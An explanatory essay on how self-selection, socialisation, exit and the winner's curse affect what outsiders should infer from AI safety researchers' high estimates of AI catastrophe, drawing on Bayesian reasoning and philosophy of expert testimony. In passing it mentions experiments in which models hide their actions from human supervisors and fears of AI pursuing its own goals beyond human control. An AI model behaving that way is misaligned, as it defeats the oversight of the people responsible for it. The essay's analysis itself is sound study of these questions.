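# Self-selection and the evidential weight of AI safety researchers' pessimism

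## The dispute and the people it concerns

AI safety researchers work mainly on reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI. Many do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. As a group, they give much higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than most other AI researchers and most experienced forecasters do. Many also entered the field because they already feared such a catastrophe. This is an example of self-selection, which happens when people choose whether to join a group for reasons connected with an opinion that someone later measures in it. This self-selection makes the group's pessimism hard for an outsider to interpret.

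The matter reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that current models are not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was his personal view, not the company's. LBC's *'They're gambling with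 our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also backed Coxon in a personal capacity. So did Paul Christiano, a founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

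Some cynics think AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Coxon's case fits this poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts that he gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, when its shares vest after six. Selection is a harder problem than insincerity, because even a sincere researcher can hold a job that only people with high estimates of the risk apply for. Outsiders want to know whether "more than 10%" reflects what specialists learned by studying AI or mostly which people became specialists.

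Coxon is not an AI safety researcher in the sense used here. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. His resignation shows that alarm exists outside the safety teams, but not how common it is there, because news outlets report on an employee who resigns in fear and not on the thousands who went to work as usual that week.

### Estimates, odds and superforecasters

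A person's catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is the probability they give for AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. People use the term loosely. Marketplace, for example, explains it as the probability that AI kills everyone, which leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Two estimates are comparable only if they share an outcome and a date. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" covers extinction over ten years and is only a minimum, compatible with both 11% and 60%. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, and he gave no number in the post. The L.A. Times combined the two in a summary line, which said that safety researchers gave more than 10% for "this decade", a period less than half as long as Hubinger's.

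The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1. Odds are convenient here because you can update them on a piece of evidence by multiplying them by a single number.

Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, where entrants put probabilities on future events and the organisers score them once the results are in. They are a natural comparison group because they did not choose AI as a career, although people who enjoy forecasting enough to enter tournaments may have leanings of their own.

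### How people become AI safety researchers

AI safety is a small field. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of about 1,000 for alignment and control alone.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that writers often define AI safety, explicitly or implicitly, by its concern with catastrophic harm. An engineer who works on making a hiring model less biased will usually count as working in AI ethics, a neighbouring field with a different intellectual tradition, so any average of safety researchers' opinions will exclude hers. Some of the selection therefore comes from how others define the field, regardless of what the researchers themselves chose.

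For years, people mainly entered AI safety through reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and wrote at length about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit those writings, and his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Many alignment researchers still discuss and publish their work on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, which strongly values explicit reasoning and probabilities. This route filters out skeptics, since a student who reads essays on how AI might kill everyone and finds them silly is unlikely to apply for a job in the field.

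The other early source of recruits was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or working time does the most good. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement's influence on the field's course as heavy. The movement's donors also pay for much of the field's training. Transformer reports that MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and ARENA, another training programme, depend on a small circle of these donors. The largest sums it cites come from Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

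Pay also affects who enters the field. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with the safety non-profit Pivotal at a third of the pay, because "the world is at risk". Few people who think the danger is remote would accept such a pay cut. This filter is presumably weaker at the large AI companies, where a safety researcher need not take one.

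Career advice explicitly links people's views on AI risk to whether they enter the field. 80,000 Hours' most important advice for people who want to do good is to work on a very pressing problem, and it judges problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness. It has ranked risks from advanced AI among the top problems since 2016, and since April 2025 it has concentrated on helping people work on the transition to human-level AI. Suppose everybody followed this advice perfectly. Those who judged the risk large would move into AI safety, and those who judged it small would go to global health or farm animals. A later survey of AI safety researchers would then find a high average estimate of the risk even if nobody had learned anything on the job. The advice is still a reasonable way to allocate effort. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to form their own views and consider personal fit,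 and it expects its ranking to be wrong in some respects. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, by contrast, addresses a reader who is already "convinced" that AI could make this the most important century in history.

People can also enter the field quickly. In 2026 Qureshi relayed a plan for moving into AI risk work within months, meant for people without a technical background as well as for engineers. Some insiders worry about how well newcomers understand the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without grasping the arguments. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* makes a similar complaint about organisations that steer people into new fields before those people know the reasoning behind the move. Neither gives a count of such recruits.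 If they are common, though, many high estimates of the risk are copied from other people, and an outsider who adds them up is counting the same opinion several times.

Until fairly recently, most academics in mainstream machine learning dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards somebody recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years. She and Sarah Wiegreffe have joked that people take up mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's internal workings, because students need advisers, funders need grantees and the pizza is free. People who join for those reasons have not been selected in the way that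 readers of Yudkowsky were in 2010. Selection at entry has probably weakened as the field has become fashionable, and an average over all its members mixes people who joined under very different conditions.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described this world before most of that growth. They argue that several overlapping communities, joined by ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority) and the study of existential risk, had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and they argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They open with a hypothetical computer science student curious about the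 ethics of her subject. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She ends up building language models at a company and spending her evenings reading papers on how to make them safer.

A later paper on research standards, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws on the study to describe close-knit networks that rely on trust and reputation and run some risk of intellectual monoculture. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents Ahmed, a critic of the field, as explaining how the community sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, but critics select themselves too. Her student, who reads *Superintelligence* and grows more worried, is hard to use as evidence because the story fits too many explanations. The book may have taught the student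 something, or she may have been the sort of student who picks up a book like that.

### Four explanations of a high estimate

An expertise effect is the part of a group's opinion that comes from evidence and understanding its members gained by studying the subject. For example, an engineer named Anna might put the chance of catastrophe this century at 2% and take an AI safety job because the office is near her home. After two years of running tests in which models hide their actions from their human supervisors, she might put the chance at 15% and be able to point to the results that changed her estimate.

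Selection at entry can make AI safety researchers more pessimistic than their peers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in a class of 100 graduates, 90 put the risk at 2% and ten put it at 30%. Eight of the worried graduates and two of the others go into AI safety. The ten new safety researchers average 24.4%, compared with 4.8% for the whole class. The 90 who went elsewhere average 2.6%, so selection also makes people outside the field look a little less worried than the whole class.

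Socialisation is a change of opinion after joining a field that comes from colleagues, status or identity rather than evidence. Suppose Carl joins a safety team believing the chance of AI catastrophe is 5%. His colleagues talk about the end of the world over lunch, and he notices that they take people with low estimates less seriously. A year later he says 25%, but he cannot name a new argument or result that changed his mind. Coxon described real talk of this kind at Anthropic, where he said he heard colleagues use the terms "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times. But people who have seen the same alarming results will also talk alike, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of social pressure. Safety researchers also disagree with each other. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks most of the experiments people cite as warnings do not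 much resemble the real fear, which is a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own, according to 80,000 Hours. He also thinks researchers will probably see the problems coming.

Selective exit happens when people leave a field for reasons connected with their opinions. If five members of a ten-person team say 30% and five say 2%, the average is 16%. If four of the calm ones then decide the work is pointless and leave, the remaining six average about 25%, and again nobody has changed their mind. Exit can also have the opposite effect. If the most frightened people resign, as Coxon did from a company's model-building side, the remaining staff will look calmer than the staff did before.

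All of these can operate on the same team. Suppose Dana joins because she puts the risk at 10% when her classmates say 5%. Experiments raise her estimate to 15%, and her lunch companions' influence raises it to 20%. A colleague who started the same day at 5%, and whose estimate never changed, has since left for a job in web search. A survey in Dana's third year records only her answer of 20%, and we can't tell from that number alone how much each influence contributed.

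The explanations also overlap. People who are worried about AI risk read more about it and may learn more as a result, so selection can increase expertise. Somebody may also study the arguments alone for a year, find them sound and only then apply for a job. Statistics would count her as a clear case of selection at entry because she was worried before she joined, even though her worry came from study. The objection that researchers believed it before they entered is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless one also knows why they believed it.

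Selection also doesn't make a belief false. Suppose that the residents of an apartment block who smell smoke go down to the cellar to look. They all suspected a fire before they got there, and a visitor who polls them will hear near-unanimous alarm. The poll is a bad guide to opinion in the building, but who went down doesn't affect whether there is a fire. The people in the cellar did smell something, and they are the only residents who have looked.

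## Theory: what the opinion of a self-selected group tells an outsider

The residents in the cellar have seen something, and a visitor who polls them wants to know how far their alarm should change her mind. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives the number by which she should multiply her odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An outsider who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% has odds of 1 to 49. If she learns something four times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, her odds become 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. If she learns something equally probable in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 2%, even if the news frightens her.

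Now imagine a research institute that hires only people who put the risk above 10%. The outsider polls the staff and finds that every one of them puts it above 10%. She would get this result in the dangerous world, but also in the safe world if enough people were mistakenly worried to staff the institute. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and polling more of the staff won't raise it.

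People don't have to be worried about AI to work in AI safety, and some join for other reasons, such as the salary, so a poll of the field gives an outsider some information. But the more strongly worry determines who joins, the less an outsider should infer from finding that the field is worried, because the poll leaves out everyone who heard the same arguments and didn't join.

### Counting the people who stayed away

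Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for taking AI risk seriously, and the 80 it persuades go into the field. An outsider thinks a sound case would persuade 10% of listeners and an unsound one 5%, since bad arguments also persuade people. All 80 researchers tell her the case is sound, but she could have predicted that either way, so the useful evidence is the share of listeners persuaded, 80 out of 1,000.

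Each persuaded listener is twice as probable if the case is sound (10% against 5%), and each unpersuaded listener is slightly less probable (90% against 95%). If all 1,000 people judged independently, she can multiply their ratios together:

2⁸⁰ × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)⁹²⁰ ≈ 300

If she had given the case a 2% chance of being sound, she should now give it about 86%. This is the probability that the case is sound, not the probability of catastrophe. A sound case might establish only a 10% risk, and then her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be about 9%.

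The ratio of 300 depends heavily on how many people heard the case. If 1,100 people heard it and the extra hundred were unconvinced, the ratio falls to about 1.4. If 1,200 heard it and the extra two hundred were unconvinced, the evidence is about 165 to 1 against the case. Nobody keeps a list of people who read an essay on AI risk and found it unconvincing, so a real outsider can't tell which of these ratios applies.

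Entry is also a poor measure of persuasion. A software engineer may accept the whole argument and still keep her current job for the salary, and this calculation would count her as a sceptic. The rates of 10% and 5% are invented. An outsider who thinks a bad argument, presented well, persuades as many people as a good one has to set the two rates equal, and then she can learn nothing from the number of people who entered the field.

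The result depends even more on the assumption that people judged independently. Many of the 1,000 will have read the same few authors, or heard about them from the same friends. If these shared sources make their reactions worth only 20 independent judgments, with the same 8% persuaded, the ratio shrinks to the fiftieth root of 300, or about 1.1, and the outsider's estimate rises only from 2% to 2.2%.

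Even a little copying within a group can make its agreement much weaker evidence. Survey statisticians count n people whose answers correlate at r as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With 1,000 people, a correlation of only 0.05 leaves about 20. Two people whose answers were this weakly correlated would look independent to anyone who watched them argue. The same correction applies to the 920 who stayed away, many of whom may have taken their view from a professor who dismissed the subject.

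### When another believer adds nothing

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), works out when a second opinion adds to a first. Goldman considers a novice who faces two experts who openly disagree about a matter she cannot judge herself. She can listen to how well each answers the other, count the further experts on each side, check what other specialists think of the two, look for interests and biases, or examine their track records. Goldman thinks counting often misleads, though it looks like the easiest of these methods.

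His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the guru X, a follower Y and the disputed claim H. Once the novice knows that X believes H, the further evidence from Y's belief is a likelihood ratio, the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true divided by the probability that Y agrees if H is false. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1, and even ten thousand such followers add no evidence.

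A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time still adds no evidence if he agrees equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong, because the likelihood ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The follower's agreement counts as evidence only if he is less likely to agree when the guru is wrong. If he would agree 80% of the time with a guru who was right and 40% of the time with one who was wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that the guru is right.

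People can meet this condition without working in isolation. They can run a separate experiment, or they can listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and find that the objections fail. So a student who searched Yudkowsky's essays for a mistake and didn't find one adds some evidence beyond Yudkowsky's own opinion, while a reading group member who skimmed the essays and accepted the conclusion does not.

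The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about the links between experts may assume there are none, and so may go by how many experts hold each view until she learns otherwise. Goldman replied that people who work in the same intellectual domain very commonly share some influence, and that a novice can know this. He seems right about AI safety, where many prominent researchers say the same author led them to join the field.

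A more hostile reply, *When experts disagree* (2006), grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general. It holds that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. At least one kind of follower should count for something. A careful physicist with no time to study AI might compare several thinkers, decide which one is the most trustworthy and then repeat what he says. She would have been less likely to pick him if he talked nonsense, so her ratio on Goldman's own formula is above 1. But an outsider rarely knows how a follower chose whom to follow.

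Zach Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply, which is whether one should have expected the agreement in advance. If an outsider could predict with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as the belief of one of them. Anyone could predict from the job advertisements that AI safety researchers consider the risk serious. It is much harder to predict how large they think the risk is and how they expect things to go wrong, and they disagree on both questions. An outsider would therefore learn more if researchers with different starting points converged on a particular mechanism or range of risk than she learns from their common concern.

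Goldman points out, however, that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists. The many machine-learning researchers with low estimates therefore can't settle the matter by their numbers unless they have each looked into it independently.

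Interests can distort a whole group's conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of papers on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries most about a bias shared by an entire discipline, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because the experts a novice would ask for a second opinion share it. Interests could similarly bias AI safety researchers who depend on donors worried about AI, and researchers at companies whose revenue depends on the public thinking that AI is safe enough to use.

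### How far members moved after they joined

Another approach is to ask how much researchers' beliefs have changed since they joined the field, rather than what they believe now. Self-selection affects the estimates that people arrive with, but not how those estimates change afterwards.

Suppose the members of a field now give an average estimate of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If their average was 20% when they entered, or odds of 1 to 4, their odds have risen by a factor of 1.33. An outsider at 2% who wants to learn from their experience can multiply her own odds by the same factor, which brings her to about 2.6%. If their average was 5% when they entered, or odds of 1 to 19, the factor is 6.33 and she ends up at about 11%. How far the current average should move her therefore depends on what the members believed when they entered. If she can't tell which starting average is correct and gives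 the two equal weight, her estimate should be about 7%.

The factor can also fall below 1. If members joined at 40% and came down to 25%, their odds have halved. The outsider should then lower her estimate from 2% to 1%, even though the field is still far more worried than she is.

An outsider who ignores the researcher's starting point can get odd results. *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that a decision maker who consults a single calibrated expert (one whose probabilities match how often things happen) about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's probability assessment by her own prior. If the outsider applied this rule to a yes-or-no question, a researcher's estimate of 25% would lower hers from 2% to 0.7%, because she would multiply her odds of 1 to 49 by the researcher's 1 to 3. That drop makes sense only if the researcher started at fifty-fifty and then found evidence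 of safety.

The outsider's calculation assumes that researchers changed their minds because of sound evidence that she has not yet seen. Carl, the safety researcher whose lunch companions influenced him to go from 5% to 25%, is assigned a factor of 6.33, the same as if he had spent the year on decisive experiments. Selective exit also raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 in the ten-person team that lost most of its calm members, although nobody had learned anything.

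Good evidence can also mislead the outsider if she already has it. She may have read in a newspaper about the experiments that alarmed the researchers. Her 2% then already takes those experiments into account, and if she multiplies by the researchers' factor, she counts them twice.

An average can also hide differences within the group. If ten people joined at 5%, and five stayed there while five rose to 45%, the group now averages 25%. The odds changed by a factor of 1 for half of them and about 15.5 for the rest. Before applying 6.33 to her own odds, the outsider would want to know what the five whose estimates rose had seen, and why colleagues with the same access to it did not change theirs.

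The calculation also assumes that what people learned before entering the field should not count. That is a strong assumption for a field that recruited through reading for years. A woman might start at 2%, study the arguments alone for a year, reach 20%, take a job in AI safety and now say 25%. Her odds have risen by a factor of about 16, mostly before she took the job, but the calculation counts only the factor of 1.33 that came afterward. An outsider who also started at 2%, and who trusted her reading as well as her later work, would move to 25%.

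It would be just as wrong to give full weight to all study done before entry. Other people presumably read for a year, put the risk at 1% and never applied. The outsider meets only the readers whose estimates rose, so the weight their reading deserves again depends on how many others did the same reading and were not persuaded. Cross-sectional surveys, which ask people only once, give little help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts. We would expect this if study persuades people, but also if only worried people study.

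### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for the drilling rights to an oil field whose size none of them knows, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win and then lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse. It can happen even if no company is biased and their estimates are right on average, because the highest bidder's estimate is usually above the average.

Choosing a cause to work on is like an auction in which the highest estimate wins. Suppose someone compares ten threats that each deserve a probability of 5%, and her random errors typically multiply or divide the odds by three. She chooses to work on the threat that looks worst to her. The largest of ten random errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here makes her odds about 5.4 times too high. She will typically put her chosen threat at about 22% and the other nine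 at around 4%. Someone with different errors will choose a different threat and put that one at about 22%. Each of the ten fields therefore fills with sincere people who think their own threat is several times as likely as it is and that the other nine fields exaggerate.

People who follow the advice to work on whichever problem is most pressing are like the bidders in this auction, and the more faithfully they follow it, the stronger the effect. A careful person can correct for this by moving her highest estimate towards the average before she believes it, just as an experienced oil company bids less than its geologists suggest. If she moves it far enough, the curse disappears. An outsider can't know how many AI safety researchers made this correction before they applied for their jobs.

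The curse also affects those who stay outside, but in the opposite direction. Some people whose errors made AI look dangerous have left mainstream machine learning or forecasting to work on AI safety, so the average estimate of the danger among those who remain is a little too low. This distortion is smaller than the one among safety researchers because nearly everyone stays outside, as in the class of 100 graduates described earlier.

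If the winner's curse explains a field's pessimism, that pessimism should fall as evidence comes in, just as a company that overpaid for an oil field finds out when it drills. If researchers entered at 22% and the right answer was 5%, years of good evidence should have lowered their estimates. On this reasoning, a field still at 22% after a decade of research gives an outsider slightly more cause for concern than the factor of 1 in the earlier calculation would suggest. This inference holds only if the research could have revealed the mistake, because a researcher whose estimate no experiment can test before the catastrophe itself may keep an inflated figure for her whole career.

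### Learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause

Philosophers have examined a related worry that people can have about their own beliefs. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (Analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are supposed to be true by their meaning alone, while the truth of synthetic ones also depends on how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he seemed to accept it because he had gone to Oxford.

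Katia Vavova (2016), who discusses Cohen's case at length in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Almost every belief has such influences, so they can't all be damaging. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives the example of someone who would have believed the earth is flat if flat-earthers had raised him, which is no reason for him to doubt that it is round.

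Roger White, in *You just believe that because* (2010), argues that such discoveries have little force of their own. On Vavova's account of his argument, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people who know the arguments disagree with him. White considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that any it had would reject the distinction. Cohen should still worry, but White thinks the best explanations of why, such as the strong case that Harvard's professors make for the opposite view, also depend on disagreement. If this is right, an outsider who tells a safety researcher "you only believe that because of the people you mix with" adds little to the observation that superforecasters disagree with her.

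Vavova thinks that you can have reason to doubt a belief even when you have learned of no disagreement, and she illustrates this with an invented experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenter then tells you that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to read the data that way, but she can't say which half you were in. You should now be less confident. You can't argue that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore not have been primed. The experimenter could in theory have been primed too, but she need not worry about a bare possibility, whereas you have evidence that the chance is 50% in your case.

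From this Vavova concludes that people must, as far as they can, revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She contrasts this principle with a stricter one, which would require people to revise unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. White objects that the stricter principle leads to scepticism about nearly everything, and Vavova agrees. Her own principle applies only when there are signs of error. Full independence is still hard to achieve in practice, because people often have no choice but to judge their own performance, as Christensen (2018) observes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*.

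Some philosophers deny that the cause of a belief matters. Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons still has them after she learns where her belief came from, and may consider her upbringing lucky. Vavova answers that this view would let a man ignore the discovery that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Others hold that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion, so it should not bother Cohen that he might have reached the other one. Vavova replies that a person can still fall short of her own standards of reasoning, and that an irrelevant influence can be evidence that she has.

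The principle applies to people on both sides of the debate about AI. A safety researcher can't dismiss her colleagues' influence by saying she was lucky to join people who understood the danger, nor can a machine-learning professor who trained when his department thought alignment ridiculous say he was lucky to have sensible teachers. Each needs a reason that doesn't presuppose an answer about AI. Vavova imagines one for Cohen: if Quine at Harvard had been magnetic and Ayer at Oxford dull, Cohen could reasonably have thought the Harvard students more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's charisma. The safety researcher could likewise ask whether her team rewards people who report reassuring results, and the professor could ask whether anyone in his department had read the papers they ridiculed.

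Cohen chose Oxford for reasons that had nothing to do with analytic sentences, and he apparently formed his opinion of them there. Many safety researchers had their opinion first and chose their workplace to match, so "you only believe that because you work in AI safety" gets the order of events wrong in their case. Vavova mentions that the philosopher Helen De Cruz counts self-selection among the irrelevant influences, but selection at entry need not have influenced anybody's belief. It mainly affects whose beliefs an outsider hears. Selection still gives a researcher a reason to lower her estimate, because of the winner's curse. She can know, without revisiting any argument about AI, that people who choose a problem for its size have tended to overrate it, and that she is one of them.

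Vavova gives no general answer to how much one should revise, because it depends on how strong the signs of error are and how much damage the influence does. An outsider with rough guesses about both can still calculate an estimate. Suppose she would adopt the field's 25% if it rested on good evidence, but would stay at 2% if it rested on the influence of researchers' peers. Her estimate should be 13.5% if she thinks the two equally likely, and 4.3%, still more than double her starting point, if she gives good evidence only a 10% chance.

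An outsider will often have no basis for choosing between one chance in two and one in ten. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the discovery can then be a reason to address the worry, whatever it implies about the belief. The outsider's obvious response is to read the arguments about AI risk herself, although most of them will come from people who thought the subject worth writing about.

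## Theory: arguments studied mainly by those who accept them

A common reply to the low risk estimates of forecasters and machine-learning professors is that they have not engaged with the arguments. This is true of many of them, and it is consistent with the survey in which the least worried AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. If careful study reliably produced worry, an outsider could set aside the sceptics' estimates and trust those who had studied the arguments.

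The economist Philip Trammell has another explanation for why people who have studied the arguments agree, which applies equally to true and false claims. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of it in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People come across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hear a first round of arguments. Each listener judges the strength of these arguments with a random error that averages zero. Those who find them weak leave. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and again leave or stay. After several rounds most of those left are believers, but only people who found the earlier arguments compelling heard the later ones. Trammell says that most people picked at random and made to hear every argument would not be convinced.

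### A case with five steps

Suppose 1,000 people start reading an argument that AI is dangerous. It claims that companies will build AI more capable than people, that this AI will have goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with ours, that its developers won't notice in time, and that nobody will then be able to stop it. At each claim, 30% of the remaining readers are unconvinced and stop reading. That leaves 700 readers after the first claim and 168 after the fifth, so about 17% accept the whole argument.

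Of the original 1,000 people, 832 rejected some part of the case. But if an outsider polls only the 240 who read as far as the fifth step, she will find that 70% accept the conclusion. If she polls only people who went on to work on the problem, she will find almost no dissent, because nearly all of them come from the 168 who accepted it.

The believers also have an answer for each of those 832. Whichever step a sceptic stopped at, they can truthfully tell her that most people who considered that step accepted it. Trammell finds this more disturbing than the agreement itself, because a comfortable majority can accept each step of a long argument while five readers in six never reach its conclusion.

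Whether the missing readers matter depends on why they stopped. If two-thirds of those who left at each step were bored or busy, and would have accepted the step had they kept reading, then only 10% of readers reject any given step on its merits, and 59% of a captive audience would accept all five. If everyone who left was bored, the whole captive audience would be convinced. The outsider can't tell these cases apart by looking at the people who finished, because in each case 168 people finish and they all agree.

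People who stop because they disagree can also have better or worse reasons. One reader gives up at step five because she thinks we could just switch the AI off. If the next chapter answers her well, the outsider loses little by her absence. Another stops because it all seems like science fiction, but she would have said that about a sound argument too. A third trains models for a living and stops at step two because she thinks it misdescribes how they acquire goals. If she is right, the 168 are the people who failed to spot the mistake, and her departure matters more than those of a hundred readers who left out of boredom. The missing drop-outs are therefore a problem to the extent that people leave more often, or with better objections, when the argument is wrong.

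If the case requires all five steps, the engineer who stopped at step two need not read the other three, because one good objection is enough. If the five steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 33%. But Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Five independent routes to catastrophe with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance of catastrophe, and a reader who had refuted one of them would still have four left. Some disputes about whether a sceptic has "engaged" are really disputes about which of these structures the argument has.

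The quality of the opening also affects how much criticism the later steps receive. In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the blogger 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, where an implausible email saves the fraudster time because only credulous people answer it. If the first step in the example drove away 90% of readers instead of 30%, about ten people would be left to object to the fifth step, instead of 72. Even if nobody intends this, a sceptic who could have found the flaw in step four may have stopped reading earlier, during the Harry Potter fan fiction.

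Raemon, another LessWrong user, replied that the critics' own writing is evidence. Raemon at first held back from accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and clever people might have made a false conclusion sound right. That changed over four years of reading published replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, because the critics did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from them. Both points seem right. If there were an easy refutation, a motivated critic like Hanson would probably have published it by now. A difficult one might take an expert months, and an expert who dismissed the argument early is unlikely to do that work.

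The filter doesn't count against a claim either. Most people who open a textbook on general relativity give up, and practically everyone who finishes it believes the theory. Noosphere89 adds that a few exceptionally able people account for much of the progress in some fields. A small group with strange beliefs may therefore have understood something that others can't follow, or it may have been misled by selection effects. Outsiders have trouble telling which, though in the case of relativity, physicists could check the theory against the orbit of Mercury.

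### Who looks for the arguments

Even someone who reads everything can weigh only the arguments that people have found and written down. The forecaster Nuño Sempere claimed that far more effort goes into finding and spreading reasons to fear AI than reasons to relax about it, and he thought this a powerful reason to distrust estimates of 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes. Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, disagreed with him at length. Sempere pointed to Bensinger's job title and remarked that no institute for scepticism about machine intelligence was paying anyone to say Bensinger was wrong.

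Suppose there are 100 considerations that suggest AI is dangerous and 100 equally weighty ones that suggest it is safe. If people have so far found 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second, a fair reader of all 60 will be alarmed.

Bensinger replied that the field is old and people have put a lot of effort into arguments on both sides. He also thought that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments much more than Christian apologists do. He added that even if people put ten times as much effort into finding new reasons for worry, the imbalance would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because there are fewer left to find.

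We can check the last of these replies with the example. Say the worried side finds half of its remaining arguments every year and the sceptics find a tenth of theirs. After one year the count is 50 to 10, but after twenty years it is about 100 to 88, and a fair reader is no longer badly misled. But if the sceptics find only 1% a year, they have just 18 after twenty years. So the field's age helps only if somebody was making a serious effort on the sceptical side. Bensinger suspected that people had put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort against it was shallow, the kind people make to win a water-cooler argument or fill a newspaper column.

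A good counter-argument can go unmade for years. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the example of Paul Christiano's 2018 essay against a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes suddenly from modest to overwhelming abilities. The essay seems to have changed many views among people worried about AI, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. This counts against the claim that an old field will have found the important objections. But Christiano was an alignment researcher, so the example also supports Bensinger's claim about self-criticism.

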